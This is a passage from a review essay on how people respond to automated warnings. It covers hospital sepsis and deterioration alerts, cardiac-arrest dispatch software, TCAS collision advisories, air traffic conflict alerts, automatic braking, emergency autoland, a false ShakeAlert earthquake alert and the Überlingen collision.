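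The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. If the hourly figures above are right, four minutes would change a patient's risk of death by less than half a percent in relative terms. The patients who waited longest may have gained more, since the share still without antibiotics after three hours fell from 11% to 5.5%. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths. Taj and colleagues had some concerns about bias because staff knew which alert they had and the two groups differed in size (256 and 318 patients).

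A US trial by Tarabichi and colleagues found a larger time saving. It randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to a system that put a flag in the patient's record and automatically messaged a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the system and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with the system and 22.5 days without it. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the AI's prediction and how much from involving a pharmacist.

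### A warning based on nurses' concern

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial with the largest reduction in deaths. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN analyses how nurses keep records, because a worried nurse takes more measurements and writes more notes than the rules require. Every hour it estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon. The icon appears on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, without interrupting them.

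Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 units in four US hospitals to use CONCERN or continue as usual for a year. They analysed 60,893 hospital stays, excluding patients who were receiving palliative care or had asked not to be resuscitated. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 in 27,869 stays without it. NEJM Journal Watch gives these as rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. A hazard ratio compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. After adjustment for differences between patients, the hazard ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78).

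Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent with CONCERN (hazard ratio 1.25, interval 1.09 to 1.43). Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, point out that more transfers can be a good sign if staff are recognising danger earlier. They also give a corrected figure for hospital stays, which were about 4% shorter with CONCERN, a smaller reduction than Rossetti and colleagues first reported.

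The extra transfers make the death counts harder to interpret because Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first serious event. A patient who was moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. At the usual-care group's rates, the larger CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, the CONCERN group would still have had about 75 fewer deaths than expected, so the extra transfers alone can't explain the difference. A count of all deaths in each group would be more convincing.

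With CONCERN, the nurse notices the danger and the system relays her concern to colleagues who can order treatment. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person checks a machine's output. The system could help staff like the Shanghai nurse who said she lacked a doctor's authority.

### Electrocardiogram alerts

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. An AI model read their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about patients in the alert group who were at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, which only just excludes no effect. If the estimate is right, the alerts prevented about one death for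 every 140 patients.

Most of the benefit occurred among patients whose ECGs the AI classified as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90). We would expect this pattern if the warnings worked, because doctors received no warning about the other patients, although Taj and colleagues treat it as a limit on the evidence. The trial randomised individual patients, and only 39 doctors took part, so differences between doctors are unlikely to explain the result.

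Another Taiwanese trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), tested an alert to doctors that a patient's heart was probably pumping weakly, and found no effect on deaths. Among 13,631 patients, the alert raised new diagnoses of this condition from 1.1% to 1.5%, but 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17). Thirty days may be too short for a new diagnosis of a long-term condition to affect survival. Taj and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers had changed how they defined its main outcome.

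### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers have much less time than hospital doctors. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the software showed a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle immediately.

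Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed cardiac arrests. On its own, it detected 85.0% of these arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

In a randomised trial, Blomberg and colleagues showed dispatchers the alert on some of the calls the software had flagged and hid it on the rest. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not. The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. A rough interval calculated from these counts runs from about 2 points worse with the alert to 7 points better. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the software had typically raised its alert some 20 seconds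 earlier. They gave CPR instructions in 65% of calls with a visible alert and 62% of the others, and this difference was also not significant.

The software had flagged every call in the trial, so a dispatcher who followed every alert would have recognised every arrest. The alerts could have raised recognition by 9.5 percentage points at most, and the actual gain was roughly a quarter of that. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, more than the alerts could have produced, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have narrowed the difference between the two groups.

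Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. But ignoring an alert was often right, since more than four in five were false. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. It is uncertain whether this would be worthwhile, because the trial did not test whether more patients survived.

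### Pooled trials

Pooled trial results are less encouraging than CONCERN's. Yin and colleagues combined six randomised trials of monitoring systems outside intensive care, with 13,716 observations. Compared with standard care, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31) for alerts from predictive models, meaning somewhat higher odds of death, and 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) for alerts based on fixed rules. Both intervals include large benefits and serious harm, so they do not show that the alerts are useless. The analysis also excludes CONCERN, which included intensive care units and covered more than four times as many hospital stays as the six trials had observations.

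An earlier analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (2022), was much more favourable. It estimated that automated sepsis alerts reduced the risk of death by 29% (interval 19% to 38%). Thirty of its 36 studies were not randomised, and the researchers used those studies as the starting point for interpreting the six randomised trials. The two analyses cover different conditions and systems, so study design may not be the only reason they disagree. In October 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues published the plan for a randomised trial in several Korean hospitals, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

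### Observational studies

The best-known observational result comes from TREWS, a machine learning system that monitored 590,736 patients for sepsis at five US hospitals. Its alerts prompted a doctor or other care provider to confirm that they had evaluated the patient. Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for measured differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among those whose alert a provider had confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

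Nobody assigned prompt confirmation at random, so this does not show that it saved those patients. Taj and colleagues explain that staff probably respond faster when the infection is obvious or the shift is well staffed, and either could improve survival on its own. Suppose that 1,000 patients have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the clear cases and 40% for the confusing ones, and confirming makes no difference to anyone's survival. Mortality would still be 13.3% among patients with prompt confirmation and 17.5% among the rest, a gap of more than 4 percentage points. Statistical adjustment can reduce such a gap only if the records capture how clear each case looked at the time.

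The comparison also includes only patients who had a TREWS alert, so even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the study would show the value of answering alerts quickly, not of having them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff addressed alerts promptly. That makes a real benefit plausible, but staff who answer alerts quickly may also prescribe quickly without them.

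Two other studies compared periods or hospitals with and without an alert, which is a fairer test. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, a model that alerts nurses. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted it would have been without COMPOSER (interval 0.3 to 3.5). Other improvements in care during the same period could account for some of the difference.

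Escobar and colleagues studied the Advance Alert Monitor as 19 US hospitals adopted it one after another. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed its hourly risk scores and passed their concerns to a rapid response team at the hospital. Among 43,949 hospital stays in which the patient's score crossed the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals already using the system (interval 10% to 22%). This is stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison because the groups depended on whether the hospital had adopted the system, not on how staff reacted to each alert. However, hospitals that adopted it early may already have had better-staffed response teams.

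### The Epic sepsis model and alert fatigue

A widely used system can perform badly without its users knowing. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis model supplied by Epic, a US hospital records company. When outside researchers tested an early version on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to Azamfirei and colleagues. These figures imply that about 66 stays in every 1,000 involved sepsis. The model would flag 22 of those and miss 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. Staff who answered every alert but did not look for other cases would spend most of their effort on false alarms and still miss two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

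Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients' data, so these figures do not apply to its current model. Local testing still matters, because in a study that Taj and colleagues cite, the earlier model's performance varied markedly among nine hospitals in the same health system.

Frequent, unhelpful alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss alerts without considering them. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital in 2022 about a sepsis alert based on fixed rules. The alert popped up whenever a doctor opened the record of an adult who met its criteria. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 62.5% said it appeared so often that it caused fatigue, and 77.5% found it unhelpful. Only nine had used the treatment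 guide it linked to.

Among the 67 respondents who gave reasons for finding the alert or the guide unhelpful, 75% said the alert appeared for patients without sepsis, and 69% said it appeared for patients already on treatment. The usual statistics count an alert about a patient already on treatment as true, although it gives the doctor no new information, so the share of true alarms can overstate how many alerts are useful. Doctors could have silenced some repeat alerts by recording a reason, but 45% of those familiar with the alert did not know how to suppress it. The most popular suggestion was an alert that did not interrupt their work, and nearly a third wanted to remove both the alert and the guide.

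Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and those most annoyed by the alert may have been the most likely to answer. The survey recorded opinions, not how often doctors missed sepsis after dismissing an alert. It still shows why a hospital's doctors might stop paying attention to alerts even if no single alert is obviously harmful.

### Dispatchers and complex emergencies

*Between Compliance and Complexity*, a 2026 study from Israel, examined how emergency medical dispatchers used software that automatically assigned ambulances. Dispatchers used it less for more complex events and more often chose the ambulance themselves. The researchers note that this conflicts with a major reason for introducing such systems, which is to help people with situations too complex to handle easily alone.

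The dispatchers may have been right, since the software's recommendations may be less reliable in complex events, when dispatchers can contribute more. But complex events also demand the most memory and attention from dispatchers, and the software can compare many ambulances at once.

The correct explanation depends on whether dispatchers or the software choose better in complex events. Suppose the software picks the best ambulance in 95% of simple events and 70% of complex ones. Dispatchers who manage 90% and 80% are right to take over as complexity rises. If they manage only 60% in complex events, they lose some of the software's benefit when patients may need it most. To find out, researchers would need to compare each dispatcher's choice with the software's, including the time spent choosing, rather than only measure how often dispatchers use the software. They would also need to allow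 for the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, since these dispatchers assign fewer simple events by hand.

### Why some alerts helped more than others

Alerts seem to work better when someone has a clear duty to respond, but naming a responder is not enough. In the COMPOSER study, patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answered the alert by saying she would notify a doctor immediately. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), 571 patients on eight wards of a US hospital triggered alerts that were either sent straight to a rapid response team or hidden. About 18% of patients in each group went to intensive care. But CONCERN displayed its score to the whole team without singling out one person, and fewer patients died.

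Alerts may also work better when the responder knows what to do next, though this doesn't explain every result. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which AI was used to detect a type of heart attack caused by a blocked artery. Hospitals already have a procedure for reopening the artery with a balloon. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to that treatment was 82 minutes with the AI alert and 96 without it. However, Copenhagen's dispatchers also had a ready action, and the Taiwanese warning about the risk of death seems to have helped without prescribing a particular treatment.

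A low share of true alarms does less harm when alerts are rare and people have time to check them. About 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were true, close to the 18% in Copenhagen, but COMPOSER sent each nurse only 1.65 alerts a month on average. A nurse can also check an alert by walking over to the patient, while a dispatcher can only ask the caller another question and has little time to do it.

Most of the alerts that appeared to help gave staff an hour or more to respond, whereas the Copenhagen software gave dispatchers about 20 seconds' notice of a cardiac arrest. No trial has sent the same alert with different amounts of warning, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the other differences. An alert can also only help if it gives people information they don't already have. Dispatchers without the alert recognised nine in ten of the arrests in the trial, while CONCERN showed doctors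 a pattern of concern that was otherwise hard to see in the nurses' notes.

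## Operating records of aircraft, cars and public warning systems

Experiments and hospital trials rarely capture emergencies that a professional faces once in several years and must respond to within seconds. Air traffic radar has recorded how trained crews responded in hundreds of such emergencies, when the collision avoidance system TCAS II instructed them to climb, descend or level off.

### How crews respond to resolution advisories

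If TCAS II follows its traffic advisory with a resolution advisory (RA), the pilots should start the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's guidance for airlines, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). This acceleration changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second, so a crew in level flight needs another 3 seconds to reach the usual climb of 1,500 feet a minute. The whole response therefore takes about 8 seconds.

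In the EUROCONTROL study *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) compared crews' responses with this standard. They used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report each resolution advisory to the ground, and the radar data show how the aircraft's vertical speed then changed. They kept the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, because a shorter one gives a crew little chance to respond. They could score 1,032 of these. The other 144 were only instructions to avoid certain vertical speeds, and could not be scored because the radar messages did not specify those speeds.

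The researchers scored each response in two ways. For the strict score, they used only the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the advisory. For the adjusted score, they compared that speed with what a pilot could have reached by then if they had responded after 5 seconds and accelerated at the expected rate.

| Response | Strict score, 8 s | Strict score, 12 s | Adjusted score, 8 s | Adjusted score, 12 s |
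|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | no separate category | no separate category | 9% | 6% |
| Wrong direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The strict score counts a third of crews as flying the wrong way, though most of them probably did not. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when the system tells the crew to level off, a pilot who responds exactly in line with the guidance will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after 8 seconds. The strict score counts this as a failure, while the adjusted score counts it as following the advisory. The researchers found that most of the level-off responses scored as opposite were late rather than reversed.

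The published figures differ mainly because of this change in scoring. The first edition of the study, from October 2020, used only the strict score. FlightGlobal reported from that edition that crews followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction on 33%. The 2021 edition removed some duplicate encounters and added the adjusted score. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites 58.7% correct from that edition, which appears to be the adjusted score for airline crews alone. In the 2022 edition, airline crews followed 59% of advisories on the adjusted score and business aircraft crews followed 40%.

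On the adjusted score, crews followed 63% of instructions to level off, but only 31% of the 270 instructions to start a climb or descent. They responded too weakly to another 39% of those 270 and made no detectable response to 23%. Twenty-two crews who had not responded to a "climb" instruction after 8 seconds still had an active advisory 4 seconds later. None of them had begun to comply by then, and two had started to move the wrong way.

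Failing to follow an advisory probably reduced the separation between aircraft, although there were few close encounters. Twenty aircraft told to climb came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of the other aircraft. Vertical separation averaged 625 feet for the two whose crews followed the advisory and 297 feet for the 17 whose crews did not respond, one of which had only 24 feet. The other aircraft's manoeuvres also affected these distances.

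Radar updates an aircraft's position every 4 seconds, so the researchers could not tell exactly when an advisory occurred, and the tracking software estimates vertical speed imperfectly. Radar also cannot show what a crew saw or whether it had a good reason to disobey, such as a stall warning, which takes priority over the advisory. Flight recorders would give a more precise record, but airlines rarely share the recorder data.

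In two weeks of recordings covering 122,068 airline flights, the collision-avoidance system TCAS II was out of service, switched off or not installed on 1.4%. On another 0.6%, it was set to give only traffic advisories for at least five minutes at high altitude. The researchers believe this was usually because the crew had selected the wrong mode. A crew might not notice this mistake, since the display still shows the surrounding traffic.

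### Why trained crews do too little

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that people obey machines too readily, yet these crews often did less than a mandatory instruction required. The difference arises partly because the experiments on automation bias included wrong advice, whereas the radar study counted every advisory as one the crew should have followed. The study therefore cannot show how crews would respond to a wrong advisory, and the same pilots might be prone to following wrong advisories as well as doing too little in response to correct ones.

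Pilots sometimes rely on what they see instead of following the collision-avoidance system (TCAS). EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) includes a survey with 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. About 36% had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those said they had failed to follow one. In more than 70% of the cases where the pilot had no valid reason for not following the advisory, the pilot had decided against it after seeing what appeared to be the other aircraft.

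What pilots see can mislead them, because the aircraft in sight may not be the one that triggered the advisory, or it may change course. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a crew continued its approach with an unidentified aircraft in sight, which then turned and descended towards them. Another crew ignored an instruction to descend because the other aircraft was below them and climbing, so descending seemed more dangerous. But sightings cannot explain all non-compliance. If they did, crews should comply better at high altitude, where other aircraft are harder to see, and Michalski and Drozdowski found no such improvement for climb and descend instructions.

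Many advisories may also seem unnecessary to the crew. Aircraft often climb or descend towards neighbouring altitudes 1,000 feet apart. TCAS II has no information that they are about to level off, so it may predict a collision and issue an instruction to level off early. The crew knows its assigned altitude and may expect the conflict to disappear. Level-off instructions made up 65% of the advisories, so pilots may be in a similar position to the Berlin students, who ignored many alarms they thought were probably false.

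Pilots also get little practice at responding to advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, calculated that an aircraft received one advisory every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would expect one about every nine years. According to Airbus, evidence-based training programmes recommend practising the procedure at least once every three years. When an advisory comes, most pilots have to fly an unfamiliar manoeuvre by hand.

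Refusing an advisory and flying it badly are different problems. EUROCONTROL estimated from its survey that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. This is close to the radar study's adjusted score, in which pilots did not respond to 10% of advisories or did the opposite. Another 31% of responses were scored as too weak, but many of those pilots may have believed they had complied. Data from 2011 show a similar division, with pilots not reacting to 11% of advisories, doing the opposite in 3% and flying at an inappropriate vertical speed in 21%. Training on why pilots must follow an advisory even with traffic in sight might reduce refusals, while feedback from flight recorders or an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre might correct weak responses.

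Both failures can be dangerous. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. In two of the seven most severe, a crew did not follow a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS II was issuing an advisory to climb.

### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

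An Airbus autopilot function flies TCAS II resolution advisories automatically. It arms at the traffic advisory and engages at the resolution advisory, aiming for a vertical speed slightly inside the required range. The pilots watch and can disconnect it at any time, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. In a trial at Toulouse, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011), automation cut the response delay to no more than 4 seconds.

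Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 airliners and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus does not give the number of advisories, but at the European rate per flight hour, and assuming ten-hour flights, there would have been about 200. It also does not say whether crews in the other 9% of cases flew the manoeuvre by hand or ignored the advisory.

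Simulator studies give more detail about when pilots disconnect the automation. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) summarises an earlier experiment in which pilots let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing and a controller had given a conflicting instruction. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) found that automatic execution improved compliance overall, but that pilots disengaged it in some of the situations where pilots had historically failed to comply by hand.

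Automation can correct slow or weak flying, but it does not resolve a pilot's disagreement with the system. The clearest example is a crossing climb, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude and the pilot may reasonably fear causing a collision. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that automatic execution of advisories increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs. They also found that a training programme was effective.

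Pritchett reports that after an automatic manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, pilots had trouble remembering their earlier autopilot settings and the speed or altitude the controller had assigned, because the manoeuvre had effectively erased them. A crew that then returned to the wrong altitude could come into conflict with a different aircraft.

Engineers can also reduce the number of advisories that crews are tempted to ignore. One Airbus function responds to a traffic advisory by slowing the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude, which often prevents a level-off instruction. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, replaces fixed rules with a table of actions computed in advance. According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, the calculation balances the risk of collision against disruption to flights and should produce fewer unnecessary advisories. This may make the remaining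 advisories more believable, but only operating records can show whether crews follow them more often.

### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts on their radar screens when two aircraft may soon come too close, but the alerts do not include instructions on what to do. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 such alerts at US control centres to see whether false ones made controllers slow to respond to true ones. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%.

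Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect, in which they would ignore true alerts or take longer to answer them. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found no association between the false-alert rate and losses of separation.

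The likely reason is that controllers did not depend on the alert. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and often changed a flight path before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier FAA report covering 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities, found the same habit. When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. They did not respond to 62% of alerts at en-route centres and 44% at facilities handling traffic near airports, and none of those cases led to an operational error. Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis, so the two projects may share data and are not fully independent.

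This fits the Berlin alarm experiments, in which the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check each alarm. Controllers can see the evidence on their screens, so they can dismiss a false alert and still recognise a true one. They have less protection when the aircraft's paths are hard to picture. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers in those cases relied more on the system but complied less with its alerts. An alert would be most useful in such conflicts, and Wickens and colleagues suggest improving the system for them.

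Allendoerfer and colleagues are less reassured. They estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. This is higher than the 45% because it includes correct alerts that gave the controller no useful information. They warn that so many interruptions add to controllers' workload and may weaken their response to a real emergency. The FAA requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. A few such failures could occur without changing the averages for several hundred alerts.

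The US result may not apply where nearly every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined a West African system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts were judged false. It warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may start to ignore the other alarms too.

### Acting without waiting for a person

An automatic system can act later than a warning system can, so it reacts to fewer dangers that would have passed on their own. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

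The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can save a pilot who is unable to respond to an alarm. In 2016 a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft dived while the instructor told the student by radio to recover, and the system pulled it out of the dive. By 2019 its developers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft. These cases are unusually persuasive evidence because flight data can show that the aircraft was seconds from the ground and the pilot was not pulling up. They do not show how often the system failed or acted unnecessarily.

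False activations are a serious problem in a fighter because pilots sometimes fly low on purpose and might switch off a system that interfered. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first and "do not impede" second, ahead of avoiding a collision. The system starts the manoeuvre without anyone's approval, but the pilot can override it.

Researchers have compared automatic braking in cars with a warning alone. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, studied police-reported crashes in 2017. Cars with a forward collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars without one. Cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. The additional reduction probably includes many crashes in which the driver would have reacted too late, although people who buy cars with these systems may also drive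 differently.

Unneeded automatic braking can cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way. Six complaints described collisions with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, because many drivers never report it. The driver also cannot ignore unneeded braking as they could a false alarm, and the driver behind may have only a second or two to respond.

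Emergency autoland, which flies and lands a small aircraft if the pilot cannot, has a much shorter record. Garmin's system was first used from activation to landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically. According to the operator, the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but chose to let it land the aircraft. The system nevertheless broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. One successful landing is too little evidence to estimate how often the system would fail, but it shows that able pilots may choose to supervise the automation rather than fly when they have other problems to manage.

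### An alert for an earthquake that never happened

Earthquake warnings leave even less time for human approval. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, uses seismometers to detect an earthquake after it starts and sends alerts to people before the strongest shaking reaches them. When a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck near Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, the first message came 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to ShakeAlert (2024). The initial magnitude estimate was correct, and the estimated location was about 5 km off.

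Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so in 16.3 seconds they would have covered about 57 km. People closer than that could not have received a warning in time. If someone had spent another 10 seconds checking the data, that distance would have grown to about 92 km. The people who lost their warning would have been among those closest to the earthquake, who usually face the strongest shaking.

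On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert sent an alert for a nonexistent magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City. According to the preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the processing software wrongly identified an earthquake in data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres. A fourth was malfunctioning, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals failed to stop the alert.

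Requiring several stations to agree is a good safeguard if their errors are independent. Here one communications fault affected three stations, so their agreement was much weaker confirmation than it seemed. A duty officer looking at the same five readings might also have believed them.

A false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada went out at 8:06 a.m. through the government's wireless emergency system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. It reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). It told people to "drop, cover and hold on", and at least one television station reported the earthquake, according to KQED. USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later. Shaking from a real earthquake would have reached San Francisco in about a minute and a half, so a human check that took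 several minutes could not have protected anyone there.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to MyShake, this was the system's first false alarm after more than 170 alerts since 2019. One false alert in about 171 is 0.6%, though with so few alerts the long-run share could plausibly be as high as 3%. That is far lower than for the sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts, most of which were false. But the count leaves out earthquakes the system missed and how many people took cover in time. A false alert also does relatively little harm when people are advised only to get under a table for a minute, although repeated ones could make them slower to do so.

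People still shape the system, mostly before and after the alert. Engineers decide how many stations' readings must agree and how the software should treat suspicious ones, and officials choose the thresholds. MyShake sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher, and the wireless emergency system targets areas where the expected shaking reaches a set intensity. A higher threshold would disturb fewer people but leave some without a warning of shaking they could feel.

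Staff can cancel an alert after it goes out and then investigate the fault. Cancelling cannot undo the first few seconds, but it can stop schools, transport operators and broadcasters from continuing to respond. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations after the false alarm, and Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress, asked USGS whether it was considering further verification. USGS says it is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while still requiring extremely rapid detection. Any extra check will have to be automatic and fast, or the people nearest the earthquake will lose their warning.

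## Accident and incident reports

Accident reports can often explain why someone failed to respond to a warning, whereas operating records usually show only how often people respond. Investigators use flight recorders, software logs and interviews to work out what each person saw, what they did and how many seconds they had left. But accident reports leave out successes. If operators catch 99 of 100 dangerous errors, only the one they miss leads to a report.

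Hindsight can also mislead. A reader who knows that two aircraft collided will notice the one cockpit remark that pointed to the danger, but the crew heard it among several others, without knowing how the flight would end. Judging people fairly means considering only what they could have known at the time.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The two aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

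| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory from TCAS II |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begins the descent just as TCAS II issues "climb" to them and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the "climb" advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
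| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction and gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS II issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and descended, but the Tupolev descended too. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's initial descent would have put roughly 700 feet between them by the time their paths crossed. TCAS II gives the two crews complementary instructions, so a crew that does the opposite of its instruction also counteracts the other crew's avoidance maneuver.

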